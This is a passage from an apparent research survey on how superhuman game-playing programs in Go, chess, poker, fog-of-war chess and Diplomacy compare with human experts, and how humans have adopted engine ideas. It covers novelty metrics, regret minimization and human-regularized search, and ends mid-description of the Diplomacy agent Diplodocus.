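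The decision quality of professional Go players changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after 2016–2017. AlphaGo's win and the release of other superhuman programs came close together in that period. The novelty index, which had been falling as expected, also jumped. These estimates compare each player's results across years, so a change in the mix of players can't easily explain the increases.

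In a regression, the first new move of a game lost about 0.61 more points of winning chances than other moves before the engines arrived. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and first new moves by about 1.11, which left first new moves only 0.09 points worse. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the losses simply add up, an improvement of 0.6 points per move comes to about 18 points. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement or only accompanied it.

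### Copied moves and new human ideas

Professionals could have produced both changes by memorizing engine moves, so Shin and colleagues ran five checks for this. When they removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the quality of the remaining moves still rose by a similar amount. Quality also rose in replies to moves that differed from the engine's choice, where a memorized sequence would no longer have applied.

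The researchers checked later moves and found that quality still improved between moves 21 and 50. Players could hardly have memorized the best replies there, because by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence not in the database. In the other two checks, the novelty index rose even for new moves that KataGo would not have chosen, and the trend hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the record and dated them just before the engines arrived.

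These checks rule out a player reciting KataGo's best moves in order, but not looser kinds of copying. A player may have memorized an engine's second choice, or a different engine's first choice, and either would count as differing from KataGo. Go players also learn many sequences that cover only one corner. When a memorized corner sequence appears in a game whose whole-board position is new, the novelty index would count the game as original. The added engine moves amount to about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, probably a small part of what professionals and their engines explored in private study.

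Gao (2022), in *PGD*, gives a reason to take looser copying seriously. The dataset contains KataGo analysis of 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021, taken from a different database, Go4Go. After 2016, professionals chose KataGo's preferred moves much more often in the first 50 moves of a game, but only slightly more often later. Gao attributes the difference to imitation, which is harder after the opening. The 60 moves that Shin and colleagues studied lie almost entirely within the stage where imitation is easiest. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, report the same pattern, but they used the same database, so their result is not independent confirmation.

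Professionals now choose moves they used to avoid, which counts as drift whether they understood the engines' moves or memorized them. The distinction matters more for a claim about human limits. If professionals improved in positions they had never studied, they must have learned some general ideas from the engines, so people could learn part of what had made engine play look foreign.

### Players with and without access to engines

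A comparison of years before and after AlphaGo has no control group, so anything else that changed around 2016, such as better training or more prize money, could have contributed to any difference. Some researchers have therefore looked at which players could use the engines, and when. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) summarize three such studies in *Computers and chess masters*.

| Researchers | Who had access | What happened |
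|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Go players, once a free neural-network engine came out in early 2017 | Quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points up in less than two years; younger players gained considerably more |
| Shin and colleagues, in another study | Go players outside the Korean army, but not those serving in it | Players with access improved; those in the army did not improve significantly |
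| Gaessler and Piezunka | West German chess players in the 1980s, but not Soviet ones | West Germans improved more; only players weaker than the machines benefited |

The army comparison is the most useful, because soldiers could hear about the same AlphaGo games as their colleagues during the same years. If players learned mainly by watching AlphaGo, the soldiers should have improved too. But army service may have left them less time to practice, and a small group can fail to show a significant gain even if its members improved.

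Choi and colleagues' dates support the same conclusion. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol gave professionals a few games to study, while a free engine let them test any position. The quality of their play started to rise after the free engine came out, about a year after the match. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, likewise date the steep rise in agreement between people and engines to 2017, when such an engine became public. They suggest that people copy the engines' solutions and then pass them on to each other.

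The effects of skill are less clear. In chess, players who were already better than the machines of the 1980s could not learn from them. After 2017, no Go professional was better than the machines, so even the best had something to learn, though age seems to have affected how much they learned. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, a study of professional shogi (Japanese chess), found that AI narrowed the gap in innate ability between players of the same age. It also found that AI changed how winning rates decline with age, but only for players with high innate ability.

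### Openings that rose and vanished

Go players most often associate the engines with the early 3-3 invasion. Professionals had usually saved this move for later, because it takes a small corner territory and gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. Engines play it within the first few moves, and it has since become an ordinary choice in professional games.

Opening frequencies over a longer period show how unusual such a change is. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, used 118,348 GoGoD games from 1600 to 2024, leaving out any game with a superhuman program. He classified each game by its first two moves, counting rotations and reflections of the board as the same opening. Players used 256 openings, but the eight most common account for 90% of the games.

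The table gives the history of four of them. The 4-4 point is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner, and the 3-4 point is on the third line from one edge and the fourth line from the other.

| Black's first move | White's reply | History |
|---|---|---|
| 3-4 point | 3-4 point in a neighbouring corner | Common in Japan for centuries; now almost gone |
| 4-4 point | 4-4 point in the opposite corner | In the earliest Chinese games, where custom fixed the first four stones; vanished in the Edo period; returned in the late twentieth century |
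| 4-4 point | 4-4 point in a neighbouring corner | Spread very quickly around 1985 and displaced many rarer openings |
| 4-4 point | 3-3 point in the opposite corner | Vanished between 1992 and 2015; came back as a rare choice after AlphaGo |

Three of these four changes had nothing to do with superhuman engines. Players can also drop a move because of one person's opinion. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized the eighth move of a popular sequence. The move had a respectable winning record, but professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards.

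Even the last case in the table is not the famous 3-3 invasion, because White plays in an empty corner. Players usually invade a corner after it has been occupied, so a measure based on two moves misses the invasion. Beheim's figures therefore understate how much engines changed the rest of the opening. A yearly count of 3-3 invasions in the first 20 moves would measure the best-known change directly.

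### Narrowing, then stability

Beheim measured variety by the effective number of openings, which is the number of equally common openings that would give the same variety. This number is 11.1 over the whole database. Variety rose in the 1970s and 1980s, then fell to a low in 1996 and to its lowest point in 2012, so the narrowing came before AlphaGo. It happened as a few large, well-connected communities of players replaced many small ones, and Beheim suggests that a connected population settles on standard moves too quickly.

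After AlphaGo, variety increased moderately. Beheim also used a measure based on KL divergence to calculate how far each year's distribution of openings lay from the previous year's. This distance rose sharply in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The same happened for moves 3 to 5. Professionals changed their openings quickly for a year or two and then settled down, without forming any major new family of openings. Beheim finds much larger changes in the early twentieth century, when players abandoned openings that had lasted for generations.

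Beheim's explanation is that self-taught engines had independently arrived at many of the openings professionals already preferred. He thinks AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to professionals in 1916 but was not necessarily so in 2016.

Three findings seem to conflict but can all be true. Openings stayed stable, Shin and colleagues found a jump in novelty, and Cerioli and colleagues cite other work in which professionals converged on fewer patterns after the engines came. If players once used ten standard openings and left known play at move 12, but now use five and leave it at move 8, the number of openings has halved while the novelty index has risen by four. Beheim's data show a similar narrowing in the most popular family of openings, where both players start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners. The number of common continuations in that family grew between 1992 and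 2015 and shrank after AlphaGo.

### Slower change in chess

Chess professionals have had much longer than Go professionals to learn from machines. According to Bilalić and colleagues, commercial chess engines reached the rating of the best human players between 2002 and 2006. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was rated about 2,000 Elo, and the best human almost 4,000. A chess grandmaster can now use an engine at home to look for improvements in an opening, then play the first part of a game from memory.

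Bilalić and colleagues measured the quality of play from 1985 to 2021, using about 11.6 million moves. For each year they studied the 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They excluded rapid and blitz games, the first ten moves of each game and moves after the sixtieth. They evaluated the remaining moves with Stockfish 16 at a search depth of 15. The trends below combine two measures, an accuracy score based on how much each move reduces the player's chance of winning and the share of moves that match the engine's first choice.

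| Period | Top 20 | Top juniors | Top seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 to mid-1990s | Flat | Slow improvement | Irregular; few games |
| Late 1990s | Improvement begins | Sudden jump around 1999 | Little change |
| 2000s to early 2010s | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | Little change |
| Mid- to late 2010s | Level, then declining | Declining late in the decade | Jump in the middle of the decade |
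| 2020 and 2021 | Clear drop | Clear drop | Still improving |

Top players improved by only about two percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2010. Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of more than eight points in the share of best moves over the same years, but they studied only world champions and their opponents. The juniors' jump is consistent with the spread of home computers and the internet, but both arrived at the same time, so the data can't separate their effects.

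AlphaZero produced no comparable jump among the top 20. Bilalić and colleagues point out that older engines were already about 200 points stronger than the best human players, and the new kind added less than 30. Players may also adopt an engine's style without playing more accurately. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style than I was before". He sacrificed material for long-term activity more often and went 125 games without a loss, but his measured accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below its peak in 2012 and 2013.

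The best-known idea players took from AlphaZero is to push a rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board, far up toward the opponent's king. The pawn takes squares away from the king and can stay there as a threat for the rest of the game. An accuracy score can't show how widely players have adopted the idea. If Stockfish rates the pawn move and an ordinary developing move equally, a player who switches from one to the other keeps the same score. The score also leaves out the first ten moves, where some of the new ideas appear. Counting these pawn advances in elite games for each year before and after 2017 would give better evidence.

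Some of the agreement between engines and people in chess openings came from changes long before engines existed. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first move as an equivalent number of equally common moves. In games from 1400 to 1800, players almost always moved the king's pawn, and the number was only 1.3. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 3.7 among top players. AlphaZero started training with all 20 legal moves about equally likely and narrowed to 7.3.

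### Agreement with an engine that has not changed

As people adopt engine moves, an old engine's play matches human play more closely. Suppose an engine from 2016 plays a new corner move in 20 out of 100 test positions, and that 5% of professionals would have played that move in 2015 and 60% would in 2025. In the other 80 positions, half of the professionals agree with the engine in both years. The engine's agreement with professionals then rises from 1 + 40 = 41% in 2015 to 12 + 40 = 52% in 2025, even though its moves are the same.

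In this example, a stronger engine from 2025 plays the same corner moves, but in 10 of the other 80 positions it replaces a common human move with one that only 10% of professionals choose in either year.

| Professionals | Engine from 2016 | Stronger engine from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 41% | 37% |
| 2025 | 52% | 48% |

The stronger engine agrees with professionals four percentage points less often than the weaker one, whichever set of professionals is used, so it has moved further from human play. But a researcher who compared each engine with the professionals of its own time would see agreement rise from 41% to 48% and conclude that stronger engines play more like people.

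Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing every engine on the same human games, such as Go games from before 2016. A model of human play might give the same move a probability of 0.5% for 2016 and 20% for 2026, so any count of "moves that people almost never play" needs to specify the year of play. Real changes are usually smaller than in this example. In Carlson's comparison, professionals' agreement with the same KataGo search rose by only about three points between 2014–15 and 2025.

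Professionals have not moved toward engines in every respect. The tension of professional games has risen since AlphaGo, but Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals now place stones slightly farther from the edge of the board and more often next to enemy stones. In games between engines of mixed strength, stones are closer to the edge and less often next to enemy stones than in human games.

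### Other explanations for the change

Memory is hard to separate from skill in chess too. Strong players can prepare about 20 moves, and Bilalić and colleagues excluded only the first ten, so some of the rise in measured accuracy could come from engine lines that players had memorized. Excluding each player's first 20 moves would reduce this possible effect.

These studies use an engine to score the quality of human play. KataGo probably favors some of the same moves as the other self-play programs that professionals study. If these programs overrate a certain kind of position, professionals who copy them will get higher quality scores without playing better. Shared errors are unlikely to account for the whole improvement, because these engines beat every human player by a wide margin. But comparing the results of players who did and did not learn from engines, as in the Korean army study,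 is a useful check that doesn't depend entirely on an engine's evaluations.

Some players may have secretly used engines during online games. Cheating can't have started the improvement in Go, which began before the pandemic moved many tournaments online. In chess, cheating should have raised accuracy in 2020 and 2021, when many elite players competed from home, but measured accuracy fell. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits and playing from home made people play worse. Those averages could still include a few cheats, and the risk is greater for databases of online games than for records of supervised tournaments.

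The people in the databases have changed as well. In Gao's data, players aged 30 to 50 dominated professional Go before 1990, while players in their twenties have played most games this century. New leagues have also added many more games. In shogi, the spread of AI seems to have led some players to retire earlier. Retirements can raise the average rate at which players match an engine even if nobody changes how they play. If half of a group matches an engine 30% of the time and the other half 40%, the average rises from 35% to 40% when the first half retires.

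Shin and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing players with themselves. Gao's yearly averages don't make that adjustment, and Bilalić and colleagues chose a new top 20 each year. But it makes no difference to the human baseline whether the same professionals changed their moves or younger ones replaced them, because an engine's moves will match those in recent games more often either way.

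## Poker strategies that surprised expert players

In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player chooses it, because opponents can't see the player's cards. In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a move is good or bad regardless of what else the player might have done there. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses bluffing as an example. Any competitive strategy needs some bluffs, but a player who bluffs all the time will lose. An expert who sees one strange bet therefore can't tell whether it was a mistake. The same bet could be part of a good strategy if the player makes it 5% of the time in such situations, and part of a bad one if they make it 50% of the time.

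The strongest poker programs are designed to approximate an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent, provided the players alternate seats.

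### How a program learns when to bluff

Suppose the pot holds $100 and there is one bet left to make. Player A knows whether their own hand is certain to win or certain to lose. Player B knows only that the two are equally likely. A can check, which means betting nothing, and the better hand then takes the pot. A can instead bet $200, and B must then either call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot.

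B should always fold if A bets only strong hands. If A bets every hand, B should always call, because B risks $200 for an even chance of winning $300. In equilibrium, A bets every strong hand and two thirds of the weak ones, and B calls a third of the time. B then earns the same by calling as by folding, and A earns the same by betting a weak hand as by checking it.

Counterfactual regret minimization finds such frequencies through self-play:

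1. Every action starts out equally likely.
2. The program works out what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. For A's weak hand, a bet wins $100 if B folds and loses $200 if B calls, an average of −$50. Checking earns nothing.
3. It subtracts the average result of the player's current strategy, here −$25. The difference is the action's regret, −$25 for betting and +$25 for checking.
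4. It adds each regret to a running total for that action, and does the same for every other decision, including B's.
5. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their totals and ignores any action with a negative total.
6. After many rounds, it takes the average of all the strategies it has used.

| Round | A bets a weak hand | B calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
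| 3 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 0% |
| Average over many rounds | Approaches 67% | Approaches 33% |

Strategies swing widely from round to round. Player A stops bluffing after the first round, so player B loses by calling A's strong hands and starts to fold, which makes bluffing profitable again. The average strategy across rounds is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium only in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).

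This method does not draw on human habits, so it gives rare and popular actions the same starting probability. By contrast, AlphaGo's search had to overcome a low prior before it tried a rare move.

### The solution of limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the others, and bets in up to four rounds. The limit version fixes the size of bets and caps the number of raises. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved the two-player limit game. They computed a strategy called Cepheus by running a variant of counterfactual regret minimization on 200 computers for 68.5 days. A perfect opponent could gain less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the remaining errors in Cepheus, where the big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. Someone who played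 against Cepheus 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably distinguish it from an exact solution.

Cepheus's strategy matched expert opinion on two old questions. The dealer has an advantage, worth about 88 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and should almost never limp (open by calling the big blind instead of raising or folding). Some players defended limping with certain hands, but Cepheus limps 0.06% of the time overall and no more than 0.5% of the time with any hand.

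Cepheus also departs from common practice. As the non-dealer, it plays a wider range of hands than most people do and re-raises much more often with low pairs such as threes. As the dealer, it rarely makes the final allowed raise in the first betting round, although some strong players do so with many hands. It makes that raise less than 0.01% of the time even with two aces, the best starting hand.

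These frequencies come from one equilibrium, and other equilibria with different frequencies may exist. Cepheus therefore shows that a player can fold less often than people do and still be unbeatable, but not that every perfect player would use its exact mix.

### Libratus and very large bets

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips, which makes the game far too large to solve in the same way. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus first computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out a more detailed one for the later part of each hand during play. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in the two-player game, who competed for shares of $200,000. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

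The size of some bets surprised the professionals most. Dharna and colleagues write that Libratus won with aggressive overbets (bets larger than the pot), which were not part of top-level play at the time. Sandholm and Brown's *Science AMA Series* (2017), a question session with Libratus's developers, includes the remark that the program could bet from 0.1 to 20 times the pot and used extreme sizes where people never had.

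The earlier example shows why such bets can be correct. The table gives the equilibrium for different bet sizes with the same $100 pot. If A always checks, A wins $50 on average.

| A's bet | A bets a weak hand | B calls | A's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 33% | 67% | $67 |
| $200 | 67% | 33% | $83 |
| $2,000 | 95% | 5% | $98 |

Larger bets earn more, but only if A bluffs at about the right rate. If A never bluffs or always bluffs, an opponent who notices can limit A's earnings to $50 at any bet size, the same as checking. In real poker, B sometimes has a very strong hand too, so huge bets suit only some situations.

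People may have avoided overbets partly because the mixing is difficult. In AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019), the professional Darren Elias says a later program's main strength was mixing strategies. He says people try to do this too, but most can't do it in a perfectly random and consistent way.

Libratus used no human games, but its developers limited it to a menu of bet sizes, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot that earlier leading programs had often used. An algorithm chose some of the sizes for early in the hand. Brown and Sandholm also built a part of the program that used the professionals' bets to decide where to add detail to its strategy. Some of the improvement during the match therefore came from responding better to human bets, rather than from inventing stranger ones.

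### Pluribus, limping and donk bets

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Starting from random play, it computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, then refined that strategy by searching during each hand. The developers tested it against people who had each won more than a million dollars at poker.

| Test | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per 1,000 hands | Standard error |
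|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 over 12 days | 48 big blinds | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional (two took part separately) | 5,000 for each professional | 32 big blinds | 15 |

Both results are statistically significant, but the margins are uncertain. They come from a method that removes much of the luck from the results.

Pluribus's play confirmed the advice against limping for every player except the small blind, who has already put in half the big blind and can call for less. This exception does not hold in two-player limit poker, where the dealer has the small blind and Cepheus almost never limps.

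The poker program Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next, instead of leaving the initiative to the player who made the earlier bet. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, professionals usually consider this a mistake.

*Let's Read Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, an online discussion, includes a plausible explanation. A new shared card sometimes helps the caller's likely hands and hurts the other player's. The other player may then check even with strong hands, so the caller does better by betting immediately. Professionals may leave out these bets because a balanced strategy that includes them is complicated and gains little. If so, they leave out the bets to keep their strategy easy to remember, not because they misunderstand the position.

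The evidence for these lessons varies in strength:

| Type of finding | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert practice confirmed | The dealer has the advantage in two-player limit hold'em, and should almost never limp | Near-exact solution |
| Expert practice confirmed | In six-player no-limit, only the small blind should limp | Strategy of a program that beat professionals |
| Expert practice corrected | Non-dealers can play more hands, and dealers can make the final early raise less often | Near-exact solution, but other equilibria may differ |
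| Expert practice corrected | Donk bets have a regular place in strong play | Strategy of a program that beat professionals |
| Frequencies people had not used | Bets of many times the pot, mixed with the right number of bluffs | Strategy of a program that beat professionals, and its developers' account |

Pluribus's strategy is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium, because the game has six players. Even an equilibrium strategy would not protect a player in that game, since the others may be following a different equilibrium. Pluribus's win shows that donk bets can be part of a very strong strategy, but it might also have won with fewer of them. Playing the full version against one that can't make donk bets would measure how much they contribute.

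### Whether professionals have copied the programs

There is much less evidence that human players have adopted AI strategies in poker than in Go and chess. In 2019, Carnegie Mellon University quoted a forecast by Brown, one of Pluribus's developers, that some of its strategies might change how professionals play. Dharna and colleagues give no numbers, but their remark that overbets were not part of top-level play "at the time" suggests that they are now.

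Brown and Sandholm withheld Pluribus's code because people play poker for money, so professionals couldn't use it to analyze their hands as Go players can analyze their games with KataGo. They could still learn from its published hands or from other programs that calculate equilibria. Counting donk bets and overbets in professional games before and after 2017 would show how much professionals changed their use of these bets. Researchers would need to compare similar situations, since a player who faces more raises also has more chances to make a donk bet.

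### Fog-of-war chess and Generals.io

In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the opponent's king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that searches for an equilibrium strategy across the positions that might be on the board. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of various levels, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4.

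Obscuro opens with the queen's pawn in 66% of games as White and the queen's bishop's pawn in 30%. It opens with the king's pawn in only 2%, although in ordinary chess that move is about as popular as the queen's pawn. The reason is a diagonal along which White's queen can attack the king without the opponent seeing it coming. Obscuro also bluffs. In one game, it captured with an undefended bishop because the opponent couldn't rule out that a queen was defending it. In a losing position against the top-ranked player, it sent its queen on a long route to attack the enemy king, leaving its own king exposed. The opponent didn't see the danger, and Obscuro won.

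These choices would look strange in ordinary chess, but the relevant comparison is with strong fog-of-war players, who also bluff and know about the diagonal. Zhang and Sandholm's opening figures come from Obscuro's games against itself, so they can't show whether its openings differ from those of the best human players.

Even a disastrous loss may be part of good play in this game. In some games Obscuro played against itself, one side lost its king within two to six moves because it had left the diagonal open. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are probably consistent with optimal play, since an opponent must sometimes call a bluff. An expert who called each lost king a blunder would be ignoring the odds of the gamble.

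Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without human games. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results measure the agent's strength but don't show whether it won through unfamiliar plans or by executing familiar ones better. Its replays are public, so researchers could compare them with those of top players.

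### Drift during training and search

Only one of the poker findings shows how a program's play changed as it improved. Pluribus tried limping early in self-play and gradually gave it up, so on this point it moved toward expert advice as it got stronger. This fits the early rise in agreement with human play seen in Go and chess, since Pluribus started with random play. The donk bets and overbets come from finished programs, so they show only how those programs differed from people at one level of strength.

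The University of Alberta's older programs come closer to a series of increasing strength. From 2006 on, almost every new version lost less to Cepheus and was less vulnerable to a perfect opponent. One version from 2009 did better against Cepheus but was easier to exploit, so two reasonable measures of strength can disagree. Researchers could compare each version's betting frequencies with those of experts from a single period to test whether the programs moved away from human play.

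Researchers could do the same with Obscuro. Zhang and Sandholm doubled its thinking time eight times, from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds per move. After each doubling, Obscuro won between 52% and 57% of the points against its previous setting, for a total gain of roughly 240 Elo. But the opening frequencies come from a single setting of five seconds.

A move-matching test would be misleading for these games. Suppose a program and an expert both bluff with exactly two thirds of their weak hands, as in the equilibrium of the first example. They will choose the same action with a weak hand only 56% of the time, because each chooses at random. Comparing how often they take each action in similar situations avoids this problem but requires many more hands.

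Stronger programs don't necessarily randomize their moves more, either. Obscuro usually limits itself to one to three of its most likely moves, and it scored 70% against a version that randomized more freely. Much of the extra randomness probably came from unfinished calculations, which give small probabilities to moves that shouldn't be played.

In two-player poker, there is also a limit to how far a program can move from human play by getting closer to equilibrium. Once it reaches an equilibrium, no opponent can beat it on average, and further search gives it no reason to change. Cepheus is almost there, so its strategy is essentially fixed, and people could close the remaining gap by changing their own habits. A program that tried to win as much as possible from weak players would have no such endpoint, because its best strategy would depend on their mistakes.

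## Experiments that tie a game-playing system to human play

The comparisons so far measure how human a system's moves are at a given strength. Researchers can also set how closely a system must follow human play and measure how strong it is. In some games, a system that must loosely follow human play is stronger than one with no such constraint. That would not happen if strong play depended on unusual moves, because following human play more closely would then always make a system weaker.

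### A penalty for unusual moves

In ordinary tree search, the influence of a human prior fades as the search continues. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built searches in which it doesn't have to. In the simplest version, the system plays each move a with a probability proportional to

t(a) · exp(Q(a) / k)

Here t(a) is the probability that an imitation model assigns to move a, Q(a) is the value that search estimates for the move, and k is the weight on staying near human play. Of all the ways to divide probability among the moves, this one maximizes the average value minus k times the KL divergence from the imitation model.

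In an example position with three moves, people play A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%, and their search values are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. The system's probability of playing each move is the human probability times the exponential of the move's search value, divided by the sum of these products for all three moves.

| k | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.508 |
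| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.25% | 0.509 |
| 0.03 | 43% | 55% | 2% | 0.513 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 12% | 86% | 0.588 |

At k = 0.1, the system shifts slightly toward B but still almost never plays C, the best move. At k = 0.01, it plays C most of the time. C becomes the most likely move once k falls below about 0.013, so a small change in the penalty can change play sharply.

A rare move becomes as likely as a popular one only if its value is higher by k times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their human probabilities. A is 600 times as popular as C, so C would need an advantage of 0.64 at k = 0.1 but only 0.064 at k = 0.01. More calculation can correct errors in the estimates of Q, but it won't make C more likely if those estimates are already right. A later section discusses proposals by some AI safety writers to put similar limits on other systems.

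### More strength and better prediction in chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search with a fixed budget of 50 simulations. They took the prior and the value estimates from networks trained on human games. For chess they used the Maia networks, and for Go they used a new network trained on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014. With the budget fixed, a smaller constant c in the search rule ties the search less closely to the prior.

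The table shows how often each version predicted the human move, and its results over 1,000 games against the same network without search. The chess column uses Maia 1900 to predict players with ratings in the 1900s, and the Go column uses professional games from 2015 and 2016.

| c | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: score against no search | Go: moves predicted | Go: score against no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
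| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

As the tie to human play loosened, strength rose at every step, while agreement with people rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Some search therefore improved both strength and prediction of human play. The theory predicts this rise and fall in agreement, and here it appeared in one system with only one setting changed. The changes in agreement are small but much larger than the standard error of about 0.1 points.

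In the original Maia study, adding search made Maia's predictions worse, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the study's use of a standard engine's settings. The best setting also depends on the players. For players rated around 1100, search improved Maia's accuracy by only 0.2 points, and it already lowered accuracy at c = 2. For players rated in the 1900s, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games but 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. The 2.2-point figure is uncertain by about half a point, but we would expect this pattern if people calculate more when they have more time.

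These results provide little evidence about superhuman play. Maia 1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitates, so search at first brought it closer to their level. The strength tests used that same weak network as the opponent, not a person. Jacob and colleagues also tested three KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, that had no tie to human play. These matched human Go moves about 35%, 43% and 43% of the time, so agreement rose and then levelled off, as it did for ELF OpenGo.

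### Diplomacy without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, a good move can fail if other players don't understand it. Seven players control European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. A player wins by controlling 18 centres, which is very hard without help. The programs described first play the "no-press" form, in which players can't exchange messages and must signal their intentions through their moves.

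Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Its average was 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained to exploit DORA's weaknesses scored 90.5% against it.

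The seven-player results were very different. When nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Equally good players therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent at a table with six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, uses networks trained on human games and looks one turn ahead. "Human-start agent" is a version of Bakhtin and colleagues' agent that began with networks trained on human games.

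| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-style players, but a human-style player among DORAs did far worse. DORAs from two separate training runs also played poorly together, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. When the roles in the third row were reversed, the single copy scored only 3.2%. DORA plays well with copies of itself but badly with almost all other players, so its result among human-style players doesn't show that it plays badly in general.

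### Why several equilibria make departures costly

A supporting order works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. Suppose two neighbours can together defeat a third player by attacking in either the north or the south. Each gains 0.6 if both choose the north, 0.7 if both choose the south, and nothing if they choose differently. Both attacking in the north and both attacking in the south are equilibria, since neither player would gain by changing alone.

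Suppose two partners earn 0.7 if both attack in the south, 0.6 if both attack in the north, and nothing if they split up. Copies of a self-play program may settle on the south, where they earn more. But if 95% of people attack in the north, the program's attack in the south earns 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 on average with a human partner, while an attack in the north would earn 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The south is better only if more than 46% of partners also choose it. More self-play will not reveal this, because the program's training partner always makes the same choice.

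The problem arises in the Diplomacy example because the players must choose the same equilibrium. Having several equilibria isn't enough to cause it. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe even if the opponent follows a different equilibrium.

Training a program first on human games makes it more likely to learn human conventions, but further self-play can pull it away from them. Bakhtin and colleagues got the best results from their agent that started this way by stopping its training early. They also kept the original human-trained network unchanged and used it to suggest actions during training games.

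### Diplomacy with a human anchor

Jacob and colleagues instead applied their penalty during search. They placed one copy of their agent among six copies of an imitation model, which chose humanlike moves but played worse than strong players.

| k | Score among six imitation models |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

The agent was strongest with a small penalty. At k = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model did and still scored well above 14.3%. At k = 0.001, it was stronger than the version with no penalty and predicted human moves better. The advantage in strength was smaller against a mixed group of eight programs, where it scored 32.9%, compared with about 31% to 32% for searches without a penalty.

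Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then added the penalty to self-play training to produce the agent Diplodocus. On each turn, it works as follows:

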